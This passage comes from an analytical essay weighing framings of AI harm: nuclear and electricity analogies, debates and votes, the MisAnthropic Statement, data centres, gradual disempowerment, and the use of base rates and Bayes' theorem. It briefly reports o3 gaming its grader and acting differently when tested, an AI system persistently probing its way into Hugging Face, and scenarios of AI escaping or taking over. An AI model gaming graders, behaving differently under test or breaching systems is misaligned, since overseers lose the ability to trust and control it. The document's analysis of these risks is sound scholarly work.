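Some people who fear catastrophe face a similar complaint, because they reject comparisons with electricity or the internet but then compare AI with nuclear weapons. Bourgon did this before the Canadian committee, and Yudkowsky and Soares do it too. In May 2023, many leading AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". According to the newsletter writer Parekh, in *AI*, Amodei also likened selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear technology to North Korea.

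Whether comparing AI with earlier technologies is fair depends on what the comparison is meant to prove. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the inference that people will survive AI because they survived earlier technologies. They point out that a society can learn from a boiler explosion only because somebody survives it. But they use nuclear weapons to show that governments can cooperate to restrict a dangerous technology when their leaders believe the danger is real. The two arguments are consistent because a single case is enough to show that something is possible.

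The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker as evidence that superintelligence is dangerous. By the end of 1945, people knew what an atomic bomb did to a city. Before the first test, physicists had worried that the bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, but they could calculate that it would not. Nobody can do a similar calculation for superintelligence, as Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise. That is a reason for caution, but it also means that their prediction of disaster lacks the kind of support that the danger of nuclear war has. Nuclear weapons also do not choose their own targets, so the precedent is not evidence about a machine with aims of its own.

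Benefit-focused writers use nuclear history too. In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (October 2023), Andreessen treats civilian nuclear power as a technology that people feared too much, and calls the precautionary thinking that held it back perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. Writers can legitimately compare AI to either power stations or weapons, because these are different things, but they have to explain why AI resembles one more than the other.

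### The Munk Debate

Four researchers debated these accounts in Toronto on 22 June 2023. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* gives the motion as "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark spoke for it. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell spoke against it.

LeCun's view was close to the technology-generic framing. A week earlier he had told the BBC that asking how to make advanced AI safe was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe before anyone had built one. Engineers eventually made jets extremely reliable, and he expected the same of AI. Mitchell had argued in the *New York Times* in 2019 that a machine with superhuman intelligence would surely have the common sense to see what people wanted. But a machine can understand what people want and still do something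 else, as the late version of o3 did.

Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion and 33 percent opposed it. According to the blog Global Nerdy, the opponents gained 4 percentage points by the end, which would put the final vote at about 63 to 37. LeCun and Mitchell won because the Munk Debates award victory to the side that changes more minds, but a clear majority still thought that AI posed an existential threat.

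The vote is poor evidence about AI. Roy Thomson Hall seats about 2,600 people, so a 4-point shift was at most about a hundred people. The word "poses" also left the motion so vague that someone who thought the chance of extinction was 2 percent could reasonably have voted either way.

An audience can also strongly disagree with the sceptics who won in Toronto. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people who attended a talk and discussion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard. Among the 89 who completed both questionnaires, the median estimate afterwards was a 70 percent chance of extinction or severe loss of power over the future if AI development continued unimpeded. Because these people had chosen to attend an event about a book with that title, their answers do not represent the views of Harvard, let alone the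 public. One of the two researchers had also co-written the book.

### Who profits from hope and fear?

Each side also accuses the other of serving an interest. Andreessen borrowed the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers", which the economist Bruce Yandle coined in 1983 to explain why unlikely allies support the same regulations. During American Prohibition, many Baptists wanted to ban alcohol for moral reasons, while bootleggers profited from selling it illegally. In Andreessen's view, the Baptists are people who sincerely worry about AI, and the bootleggers are executives who would profit if new rules kept smaller competitors out of the market.

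People who worry more about present harms make a related charge. An essay in Undark asks why the people who build and profit from AI are also leading the call to worry about extinction. One reason it offers is that warning about a hypothetical threat costs a company much less than dealing with the harm it is already doing. The warning can also advertise the product by implying that it is extremely powerful.

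Both sides have interests at stake. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI companies, and in its podcast episode *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023) he argued that the free market should decide the future of AI. Organisations that warn about extinction depend on donors who share their fears, and Yudkowsky and Soares are selling a book.

These interests are good reasons to check what people say, but they do not show that anyone is lying. One way to judge sincerity is to ask what a person stands to lose by speaking, though a sincere person can still be wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI later let its former employees keep their shares. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that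 the researcher Jacob Coxon was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, and said that both cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. Neither man's warning fits the theory that people warn about AI to help sell it.

The theory is more plausible for companies, which can gain from both hope and fear. Anthropic has attracted researchers who fear AI and investors who expect to profit from it. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) describes how the company is now losing some of the allies in the safety movement who helped create it.

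### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signers said Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accused the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors and employees while weakening its promises and lobbying for regulation that suits it, and concluded that it is "not a safe AI company".

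The Center for AI Safety organised the statement. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, and that the share sale raised over $81 billion, more than any before it. The signers included Soares and the founder of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt advanced AI development. Guillaume Verdon, who under the name Beff Jezos founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed, as did Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, as saying that the signers "disagree on almost everything".

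The signatories could agree because the accusation fits both accounts of AI. If Anthropic's warnings are right, the company is helping to create a danger that could kill everyone, which could be Soares's reason for signing. If the warnings are exaggerated, it is frightening people to gain power and customers, which could be Verdon's. The long and varied list of signatories is therefore evidence of distrust in Anthropic, but does not favour either framing of AI's harms.

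The first accusation has solid support. Anthropic told prospective investors that it might be about to meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration by AI, and METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had already doubled. Constantin also describes the second accusation, that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development even if competitors kept going.

The accusation of self-serving lobbying is harder to judge. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, complains that Anthropic would not support a California safety bill in 2024 until legislators removed important provisions. Anthropic did ask for those changes, but after getting many of them, it told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and in 2025 it endorsed another California law on advanced AI. A company that wanted no regulation would have had little reason to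 do either, though Anthropic may still have preferred rules it could easily meet.

Soares gave a fuller version of the argument the next day in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He describes the usual defence of AI executives, that they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. He is not sure whether that can justify building something that threatens everyone, but he is sure that anyone who does so has a duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. Amodei had already called in September for slowing the field down, and Soares's standard raises the question of how much Amodei is willing to give up to achieve that.

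The signers acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, and say they singled it out because it presents itself as the safe one. That is a fair reason to criticise its advertising. But a company that raced just as fast and never mentioned the danger would escape the charge of hypocrisy, so executives elsewhere could conclude that it is better to say nothing.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

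A common objection to catastrophe-focused accounts is that they draw attention away from people AI is already hurting. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It called for discussion of actual risks and described stories about extinction as fearmongering. The objection includes a testable psychological claim, that hearing about extinction makes people care less about bias, false information and lost jobs.

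Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested for this distraction effect in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. A control group saw no headlines, and everyone else saw five with short introductions, about either catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

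Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious they would be. Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms | Effect of catastrophe headlines, first measured | Effect in the third experiment |
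|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five of the six effects are in the opposite direction from distraction. The exception is a fall of 0.42 points, in the second experiment, in how serious people thought immediate harms would be. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none were true, three or four would still be expected to pass the usual significance test by chance, so the researchers applied a stricter test. The fall narrowly failed it and disappeared in the larger third experiment. Among the increases, only the first in the table passed.

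In all groups, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophes. They also rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising if a catastrophe could threaten humanity's survival. Perhaps both seemed bad enough to deserve a high score on a ten-point scale, which left little room to rate catastrophes as much worse. Still, the experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the distraction charge, that a few alarming headlines make readers stop caring about bias or jobs.

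They are much weaker evidence about the effects of years of such headlines, because participants answered straight after reading. An individual can also worry more about both dangers at once, whereas a research funder with a fixed budget has to take money from one project to give it to another. Legislators' time and newspaper space are limited too. A politician might also find it convenient to host a summit about future disasters instead of confronting companies about present harms, even if voters cared about both.

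The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in 2024, covers both kinds of harm. It regulates AI that screens job applicants and requires developers of the most capable general models to assess large-scale risks. But the Act does not show how strict its hiring rules would have been if nobody had warned of catastrophe. To find out whether money and political attention shifted from one kind of harm to the other, researchers would have to track research grants, regulators' staffing and parliamentary time, for example before and after the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

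## What does each framing bring into view, and what does it leave out?

People who compare AI with electricity notice some harms easily and miss others, and so do people who think AI has no precedent. The table shows how each group usually describes seven harms. The last column is a judgement about tendencies, and there are exceptions. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss biological attacks, and Amodei discusses dictators. The table omits job losses because both groups discuss them at length.

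| Harm | Technology-generic description | AI-specific description | Framing that tends to omit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use | A growing industry strains the grid and raises its neighbours' bills | Computing power decides who leads the race | AI-specific |
| Market concentration | A few companies control chips, data and customers | The first company to automate its own research leaves the rest behind | Neither |
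| Surveillance | Governments and employers can watch people more cheaply | AI replaces officers who might have refused an order | AI-specific |
| Loss of skills | People forget how to do what a tool does for them | Supervisors can no longer tell when AI is wrong | AI-specific |
| Engineered pandemics | Criminals misuse a tool, so governments should guard dangerous materials | AI gives amateurs an expert's skill | Technology-generic |
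| Loss of control | Badly secured software causes an accident | A system pursues an aim that nobody chose | Technology-generic |
| Gradual loss of influence | Employers and governments save money by replacing people | AI could fill every role that gives people influence | Both |

The same facts can fit both framings. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of patients before the clinics adopted it and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so something else, such as a heavier workload, may explain part of the fall. A hospital manager who thinks of AI as a tool might make doctors practise without it, as airlines make pilots practise flying by hand. Someone who uses the AI-specific framing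 would worry more that these doctors are also supposed to catch the AI's mistakes.

### Data centres

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, published new projections on 19 November 2026. In *The Stated Policies Scenario* (2026), which takes governments' announced policies as given, data centres use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, roughly as much as Japan uses now. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026) reports that AI facilities account for about three-quarters of the increase, and that companies will not build all the projects planned in places such as Texas and Northern Virginia because they far exceed what local grids can support.

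On 3 November, voters in ten American states decided 41 local ballot measures about data centres. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*, lists the results for Ballotpedia, an encyclopedia of American elections. Voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres, including five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They also defeated 13 measures that would have helped or supported data centres. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review of large developments.

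Voters' complaints about data centres were old ones. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) mentions electricity costs and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution, and connects the votes to a fight that Black environmental organisers have waged for years. In Grove City, Ohio, voters must now approve any development, whether a data centre or an aluminium smelter, that covers over 50 acres, draws more than 20 megawatts of power or needs over 500,000 gallons of water daily.

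The 40 results show what people living near AI's infrastructure are angry about, though they don't measure American opinion as a whole. Towns tend to hold such votes where a project has already caused a quarrel, and 21 of the 41 measures were in Ohio. Nine were non-binding. The AI-specific framing does little to explain this anger. *AI 2027* describes how much computing power each company has, because it affects who wins the race, but not much about the people who live near the data centres. Even a perfectly aligned AI system would need electricity and water. Conversely, moving a data centre from Ohio to Nevada might help Ohio's residents, but it would do nothing about the dangers that *AI 2027* describes.

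### Harms with no past cases to count

People who use the technology-generic framing judge a new danger by its reference class, the set of similar past cases. This works well for boilers and monopolies, which have caused trouble many times, but badly when a harm has never happened or when whatever has prevented it may soon disappear.

In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of a building in Tokyo. Nobody is known to have died, largely because the cult had grown a harmless strain used in animal vaccines. The attack failed because the cult's members lacked skill. Its failure makes the record of past biological attacks look reassuring, but that record would be a poor guide to future attacks if an AI system could correct such mistakes. Guarding dangerous materials, as Narayanan and Kapoor propose, would still help, but the record cannot show whether it would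 be enough.

The record is even less informative about loss of control. Suppose that ten earlier technologies each had the same chance of permanently taking control away from people, and that none did. Even if that chance had been 26 percent each time, all ten would have turned out safely about one time in twenty (0.74 to the power of ten is about 0.05). So ten safe outcomes cannot rule out a very large risk. Even this calculation overstates how much the record shows, because it assumes that every earlier technology could have taken control, and a steam engine, for example, could not. The record also could not include a technology that ended civilisation, because nobody would be left to add it.

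A lack of recorded cases is not evidence that the harm will happen, either. Without such cases, people have to argue about mechanisms and test the steps they can, as Højmark and colleagues did when they changed what a model believed about its grader.

### Railway timetables and nuclear submarines

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) criticized analysts for dividing AI's dangers into accidents and misuse, which directs attention to the last step before the harm. They proposed adding structural harm, which arises when a technology shifts incentives and power, and can occur without an accident or misuse.

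Their example is the outbreak of the First World War. European armies planned to move their troops by rail, on timetables that depended on one another, so a government could not easily mobilise slowly or stop halfway. If a neighbour began to mobilise, waiting was dangerous. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them, but according to one prominent interpretation, which historians still dispute, these pressures helped turn a crisis into a general war that many participants saw as defensive.

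Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for structural harm is whether the danger would stay about the same if one person had behaved differently. They compare such harm to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the snow. AI could help create the conditions for a disaster in this way. For example, a country with nuclear weapons may rely on hidden submarines to retaliate after an attack. If a rival's AI could track those submarines, the country might feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, and the war that followed might not involve any AI.

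Incentives can also make AI more dangerous. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the project.

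This approach can apply even if AI resembles earlier technologies, and its main example is railways. It does not imply that societies will adapt in time. Its weakness is that nearly every harm has some structural cause. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, notes that a category of harms with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. The Uber crash, for instance, had structural causes but was also an accident. Asking about incentives is therefore useful for every harm in the table, but putting some harms in a separate structural category is less useful.

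### AI as something like a market

The political scientist Henry Farrell thinks *AI 2027* differs from Narayanan and Kapoor mostly on how fast AI will change things and whether it will have aims of its own. In a 2025 paper with the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans, he proposed comparing large AI models with markets, bureaucracies and the printing press. He develops the idea in *Understanding AI as a social technology*.

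Markets and bureaucracies process information that no single person could handle. If a drought ruins the wheat harvest, the price of flour rises, and a baker in another country uses less flour without knowing about the drought. A tax office reduces a complicated life to a few numbers on a form. A language model similarly reduces an enormous quantity of text to a version people can consult. Each of these simplifications leaves something out, and the people who suffer are often those it describes badly. The self-employed applicant the bank's AI agent refused might have had the same trouble with a paper form that had no space for an irregular income.

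Farrell takes from Shalizi the idea that the Industrial Revolution was the "Singularity", a moment when technology escapes human understanding and control. In Farrell's version, it is still going on. On this view, people have lived for centuries among vast systems that nobody fully controls and that cannot care whom they hurt. New technology spreads slowly partly because people fight over who will benefit. This account draws attention to how AI may change the way a society decides what is true and whose knowledge counts, a harm that neither framing emphasises.

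The comparison fits a model that has only learned to predict human writing, but it fits less well when AI finds things that nobody wrote down. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026), which summarises the 2025 paper, also discusses the 37th move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played in the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo had learned the move by playing against itself, and estimated the chance that a human would play it at one in 10,000. Developers now train language models by trial and error too, which is how o3 learned to produce what its grader rewarded. Farrell might answer that markets also produce results that nobody intended. But markets don't look for another way to reach a goal when the first one fails, as AI did when trying to get into Hugging Face.

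Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, object to familiar comparisons in general, though they are not replying to Farrell. Regulators who treat AI like a social media platform protect individual rights but struggle with its effects on public debate. Regulators who treat it like electricity inspect each use but pay less attention to who controls the models behind those uses. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would instead treat some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises. They say this describes what the systems do and does not make them persons. But "actor" is also a comparison, and it can draw attention away from the company responsible, a problem Khlaaf identified after the Hugging Face attack.

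### Losing influence without a takeover

In most stories about losing control of AI, a system escapes or seizes power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control even if no AI system ever did either. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today, but not automatically.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
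3. Companies and governments replace people with AI because those that refuse fall behind. People then lose both kinds of influence.
4. Some systems already reward things that are bad for people, such as addictive entertainment, and AI pursues those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble spreads. For example, companies that grow rich from AI use their wealth to obtain favourable laws, which make them richer.
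6. People eventually cannot command resources or influence decisions, and may be unable to secure even what they need to live.

The second step is easiest to see in government. A state needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army. This gives even a dictator a reason to keep them healthy and educated, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less answerable to them. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies and used AI for policing might need its citizens even less.

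The obvious remedy, taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, would prevent poverty but could make this worse, because citizens would depend on the state for their living when it no longer needed their work. The economy might grow quickly throughout, so the problem would barely show in the usual statistics.

Most of these causes are ordinary, including competition, lobbying and the search for savings. Only the third step requires something new, because earlier machines replaced people in some roles and AI might replace them in nearly all. Every AI system involved could be aligned with its owner, so developers' tests for deceptive models would not detect the problem. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

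Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the story includes only feedback that makes things worse. He argues that people notice what is happening and fight back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths because their institutions differ, which makes a single worldwide decline less likely. The data centre votes support his point about resistance, although those voters were defending their wells and electricity bills rather than human influence in general.

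Jedlička's historical examples support his argument less than they seem to. He acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. The Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI because the studios still needed writers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that kind of bargaining power. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, before AI has replaced the people resisting.

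Norway is a better counterexample. It has drawn part of its income from oil since the 1970s and remains one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because its democratic institutions were strong before the oil arrived. Strong institutions might likewise survive an economy run largely by AI. But Norway still needs its people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so it doesn't show whether democracy would survive in a state that didn't need them for any of these.

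### Small harms that add up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two routes to a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. A *decisive* catastrophe is caused by one abrupt event, such as a superintelligence turning the world's resources into paperclips. In an *accumulative* catastrophe, many smaller harms weaken a society's ability to absorb shocks and recover from them, until an event it could once have survived destroys it.

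Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos have made public debate nearly impossible, household devices are easy to hack, and governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets collapse and people riot. After years of disinformation, they don't trust official instructions. Governments preoccupied with crises at home cannot cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

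People who use the technology-generic framing already recognise each of the harms in this story, but it ends in the kind of disaster that people associate with the AI-specific framing. If Kasirzadeh is right, the charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms rests partly on a false choice, because reducing fraud and disinformation would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. In her account institutions break, whereas in the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, they may run very efficiently without people.

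She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more connected. She cites COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can travel quickly, but not that the damage would be permanent, because the same connections carried vaccines and most economies recovered within a few years.

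Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity an advantage because it is realistic, and proposes monitoring for signs that a society is approaching a critical threshold. But she leaves it to later research to specify the thresholds. Until then, almost any run of bad news could look like an early stage of an accumulative catastrophe, and nobody could say what evidence would count against the theory.

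### Critics of "exceptional" and "normal"

Some critics think the language used to describe AI is itself harmful. *The Myth of AI Exceptionalism* argues that describing AI as radically new, inevitable and autonomous serves particular economic and political interests and hides its continuity with the past. It places AI in a long line of aids to thought that began with early writing systems. It also draws on decolonial theory, which studies how colonial ways of organising knowledge and power have outlasted the empires, and argues that AI mainly magnifies and speeds up those patterns.

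In January 2023, *Time* magazine reported a case that fits this argument. Workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train its systems to detect such material. Poorly paid work far from the customer is an old pattern, and a reader who thinks of ChatGPT as an alien mind could easily forget that people did this work. But the article that makes this argument also grants that AI has distinctive "emergent agential properties", meaning that it can behave somewhat like an agent. This is a large concession, because that feature worries people who use the AI-specific framing, and AI can bring a new danger while continuing old patterns of exploitation.

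In a talk on 23 November 2026, *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, the education technology writer Audrey Watters argued that calling AI normal presents it as the next stage of a progress that always moves in one direction, so people feel they have to accept it. She has the same complaint about people who predict extinction, because in their story only technology has the power to act.

Watters allows that this may be an ungenerous reading of Narayanan and Kapoor, and it is, because Farrell quotes them as calling the rejection of technological determinism, the belief that technology dictates how society changes, one of their core premises. Watters also says that AI still does not work as advertised, which is hard to maintain now that it has solved a Millennium Prize problem. But her argument about inevitability does not depend on that claim, because people can refuse a technology that works very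 well, or choose a different version of it.

She relies on the historian David Noble, whose 1984 book *Forces of Production* describes such a choice. After the Second World War, American engineers had two ways to automate machine tools such as lathes. One recorded a skilled machinist's movements and played them back. The other, numerical control, followed instructions that programmers could write away from the shop floor. The US Air Force paid to develop numerical control, and Noble argues that managers preferred it because it took control of the work from machinists. Either method would have counted as a normal technology, but machinists would have kept much more of their bargaining power with the recording method.

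## Can history, forecasts or expert opinion show which framing is right?

Much of the argument so far rests on precedents, including steam boilers, telephone switchboards, Norway's oil and Noble's machine tools. There are so many precedents that anyone who knows enough history can find one to support almost any conclusion about AI, but some are much better evidence than others. People who distrust all of them usually turn to expert opinion or to whoever has forecast AI best so far.

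### When is an analogy strong?

In an argument from analogy, we infer that because two things share some features, a further feature of one also belongs to the other. The philosopher Mary Hesse analysed such arguments in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963). One of her examples compares gas molecules with billiard balls. Both move and collide, which she called the positive analogy. Billiard balls have colours and molecules do not, which is the negative analogy. The features that nobody has checked yet make up the neutral analogy, and they are the reason for making the comparison.

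An analogy is strong if both things share whatever produced the result, so counting their similarities and differences is not enough to judge it. Hesse compared gas molecules to billiard balls. The balls' colour doesn't weaken the comparison, because colour has nothing to do with why a gas presses on its container.

By that test, the comparison between AI and electricity strongly supports the prediction that hospitals will take years to get much out of AI, because they have to reorganise their work as factories did. It gives weaker support to the prediction that people who lose work will find other work, because AI may be able to do that work too. It is very weak evidence that AI will stay under control, because an AI agent, unlike a dynamo, may have a goal that switching it off would frustrate.

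### Choosing the past cases

People can also count how often something happened in a whole reference class of past cases, rather than rely on one comparison. This gives a base rate, but a case can belong to several classes with different base rates. The logician John Venn illustrated this problem with invented figures in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. An Englishman with tuberculosis belongs to both groups, so he can't decide from either figure alone whether to go.

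AI belongs to even more groups. It is a general-purpose technology, and no earlier one permanently took control away from people. It is also software, a potential weapon and, if anyone builds superintelligence, the first thing since early humans to outthink every other species. Narrower groups contain past cases that are more like AI, but fewer of them, and there are no past cases of machines more capable than people at nearly everything.

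*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating "P(doom)", the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Estimates cover almost the whole possible range. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99 percent with Yann LeCun's estimate of effectively zero.

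### A low base rate meets new evidence

Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how to combine a base rate with a claim that AI is different. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose, based on history, that people would permanently lose control of 20 out of 1,000 technologies as powerful as electricity. The starting probability that they lose control of AI is then 2 percent. Developers now find that AI systems sometimes pursue aims that nobody chose. Suppose that a warning sign like this would appear in 80 percent of the technologies that people lose control of, but also in 20 percent of the others, because ordinary faults can look similar. It would then appear in 16 of the 20 dangerous technologies and 196 of the other 980. AI is one of these 212, so the probability rises to 16 in 212, or about 7.5 percent.

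The same calculation is shorter with odds:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the evidence if people lose control ÷ chance of the evidence if they do not)

Here the odds go from 2:98 to 8:98, because the evidence is four times as likely if people are going to lose control. Suppose that AI also starts doing much of the research on its own successors, and that this is six times as likely if people are going to lose control. The odds rise to 48:98, a probability of 33 percent. But multiplying by six is valid only if the second piece of evidence is independent of the first. If both just reflect models becoming more capable, the calculation counts the same fact twice.

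| Starting probability | After evidence 4 times as likely in the dangerous case | After evidence 24 times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| 2% | 7.5% | 33% |
| 10% | 31% | 73% |

Two people who agree about the evidence can therefore reach 2 percent and 73 percent if they start from different reference classes. People who start from the same class can also disagree about the evidence. Kapoor and Narayanan think the attack on Hugging Face is what happens when a company neglects basic precautions with a normal technology. If they are right, the attack was about equally likely under either hypothesis and should hardly change anyone's mind. Someone who thinks a normal technology would not have kept looking for other ways in will give the attack more weight.

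The theorem supplies neither number. It is useful here mainly because anyone who uses it to argue that AI is different must also state what they would expect to see if it were not. It also doesn't determine how high a probability has to be before it matters. *Big bang, low bar* argues that the bar for taking a possible catastrophe seriously should be low. Even a probability of 7.5 percent would easily clear a low bar. The paper also criticises *Nature* for dismissing the fears of scientists such as Stuart Russell without comparable expertise on the other side.

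### "But AI is different"

The pseudonymous writer AgentMa (2026) complains in *But AI is Different* that people who fear AI can explain away any base rate. Rulers have kept control of coerced populations for thousands of years, which suggests that people could control AI. Those who fear AI reply that superintelligence would be more capable and more alien than any human population. They also say that a sufficiently intelligent system might pursue a single goal relentlessly, even though people and chimpanzees don't, and that a cleverer system would find a way round the chip shortage that limits AI research now. Each reply relies on a system powerful enough to make the comparison invalid, and since nobody can observe that system, no evidence can count against the reply.

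AgentMa thinks this premise is why well-informed people's estimates of the risk range from 1 to 50 percent. Historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, so AgentMa expects armchair predictions about an unprecedented machine to be even less reliable.

The complaint is justified for some arguments. By Bayes' theorem, a hypothesis that is equally compatible with every observation gains no support from any of them. Defenders of the technology-generic framing can avoid refutation in a similar way, by answering any lack of economic change, or any sudden laboratory advance, with the reply that electricity took forty years.

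Some differences between AI and earlier technologies can be observed, however. Studies of existing models have found that they can often recognise a test, and that o3's honesty depended on what it believed about its grader. AgentMa wrote in May that current systems showed no self-improvement, and in November METR estimated that AI was responsible for most of a recent speedup at Anthropic. That estimate may be wrong, but evidence of this kind could change a sceptic's mind. The further claim that such a speedup would lead to a machine that overcomes every obstacle still rests on argument alone.

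A reader, Vivek S, replied to AgentMa that history is a good guide to how AI will spread through the economy but a poor guide to whether it will automate all human thinking. Vivek S's reason was that AI has a much clearer way to do this than television or the telephone ever had. This matches Hesse's test, that a precedent is useful only where the cause is the same.

### Rival theories of technological change

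In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that the dispute is fundamentally about the philosophy of history. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect human-level AI to transform society soon, and "skeptics", who doubt that it can or will.

The transformationalist view is older than computers. In the early 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal production to predict that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later conceded that each technology follows an S-curve, growing fast and then slowing as it nears a limit, but argued that a new technology always takes over, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. His critic Theodore Modis thinks progress as a whole follows an S-curve too.

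Early data give little basis for choosing between these views. Suppose two quantities start at 1, and one doubles every year indefinitely while the other follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000. After five years they are 32 and 31, after ten they are 1,024 and 506, and after fifteen they are 32,768 and 970. Forecasters who expect a ceiling can also misjudge its height. In 2005 Modis predicted that internet use would level off at about 72 percent of the population, but Fisher and Severini note that about 92 percent of Americans now use the internet.

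They identify three questions that anyone in the debate has to answer, if only by assumption:

- Can something that is not alive be intelligent, and could people tell?
- How far ahead is it reasonable to predict technology?
- Will new ideas outpace the obstacles to further progress, keep level with them or fall behind?

Fisher and Severini believe that science cannot settle any of the three questions. They think transformationalists carry the heavier burden, since their case needs a favourable answer to all three. They also warn that believing advanced AI is inevitable can help bring it about, because companies and countries that believe this will race to get it first.

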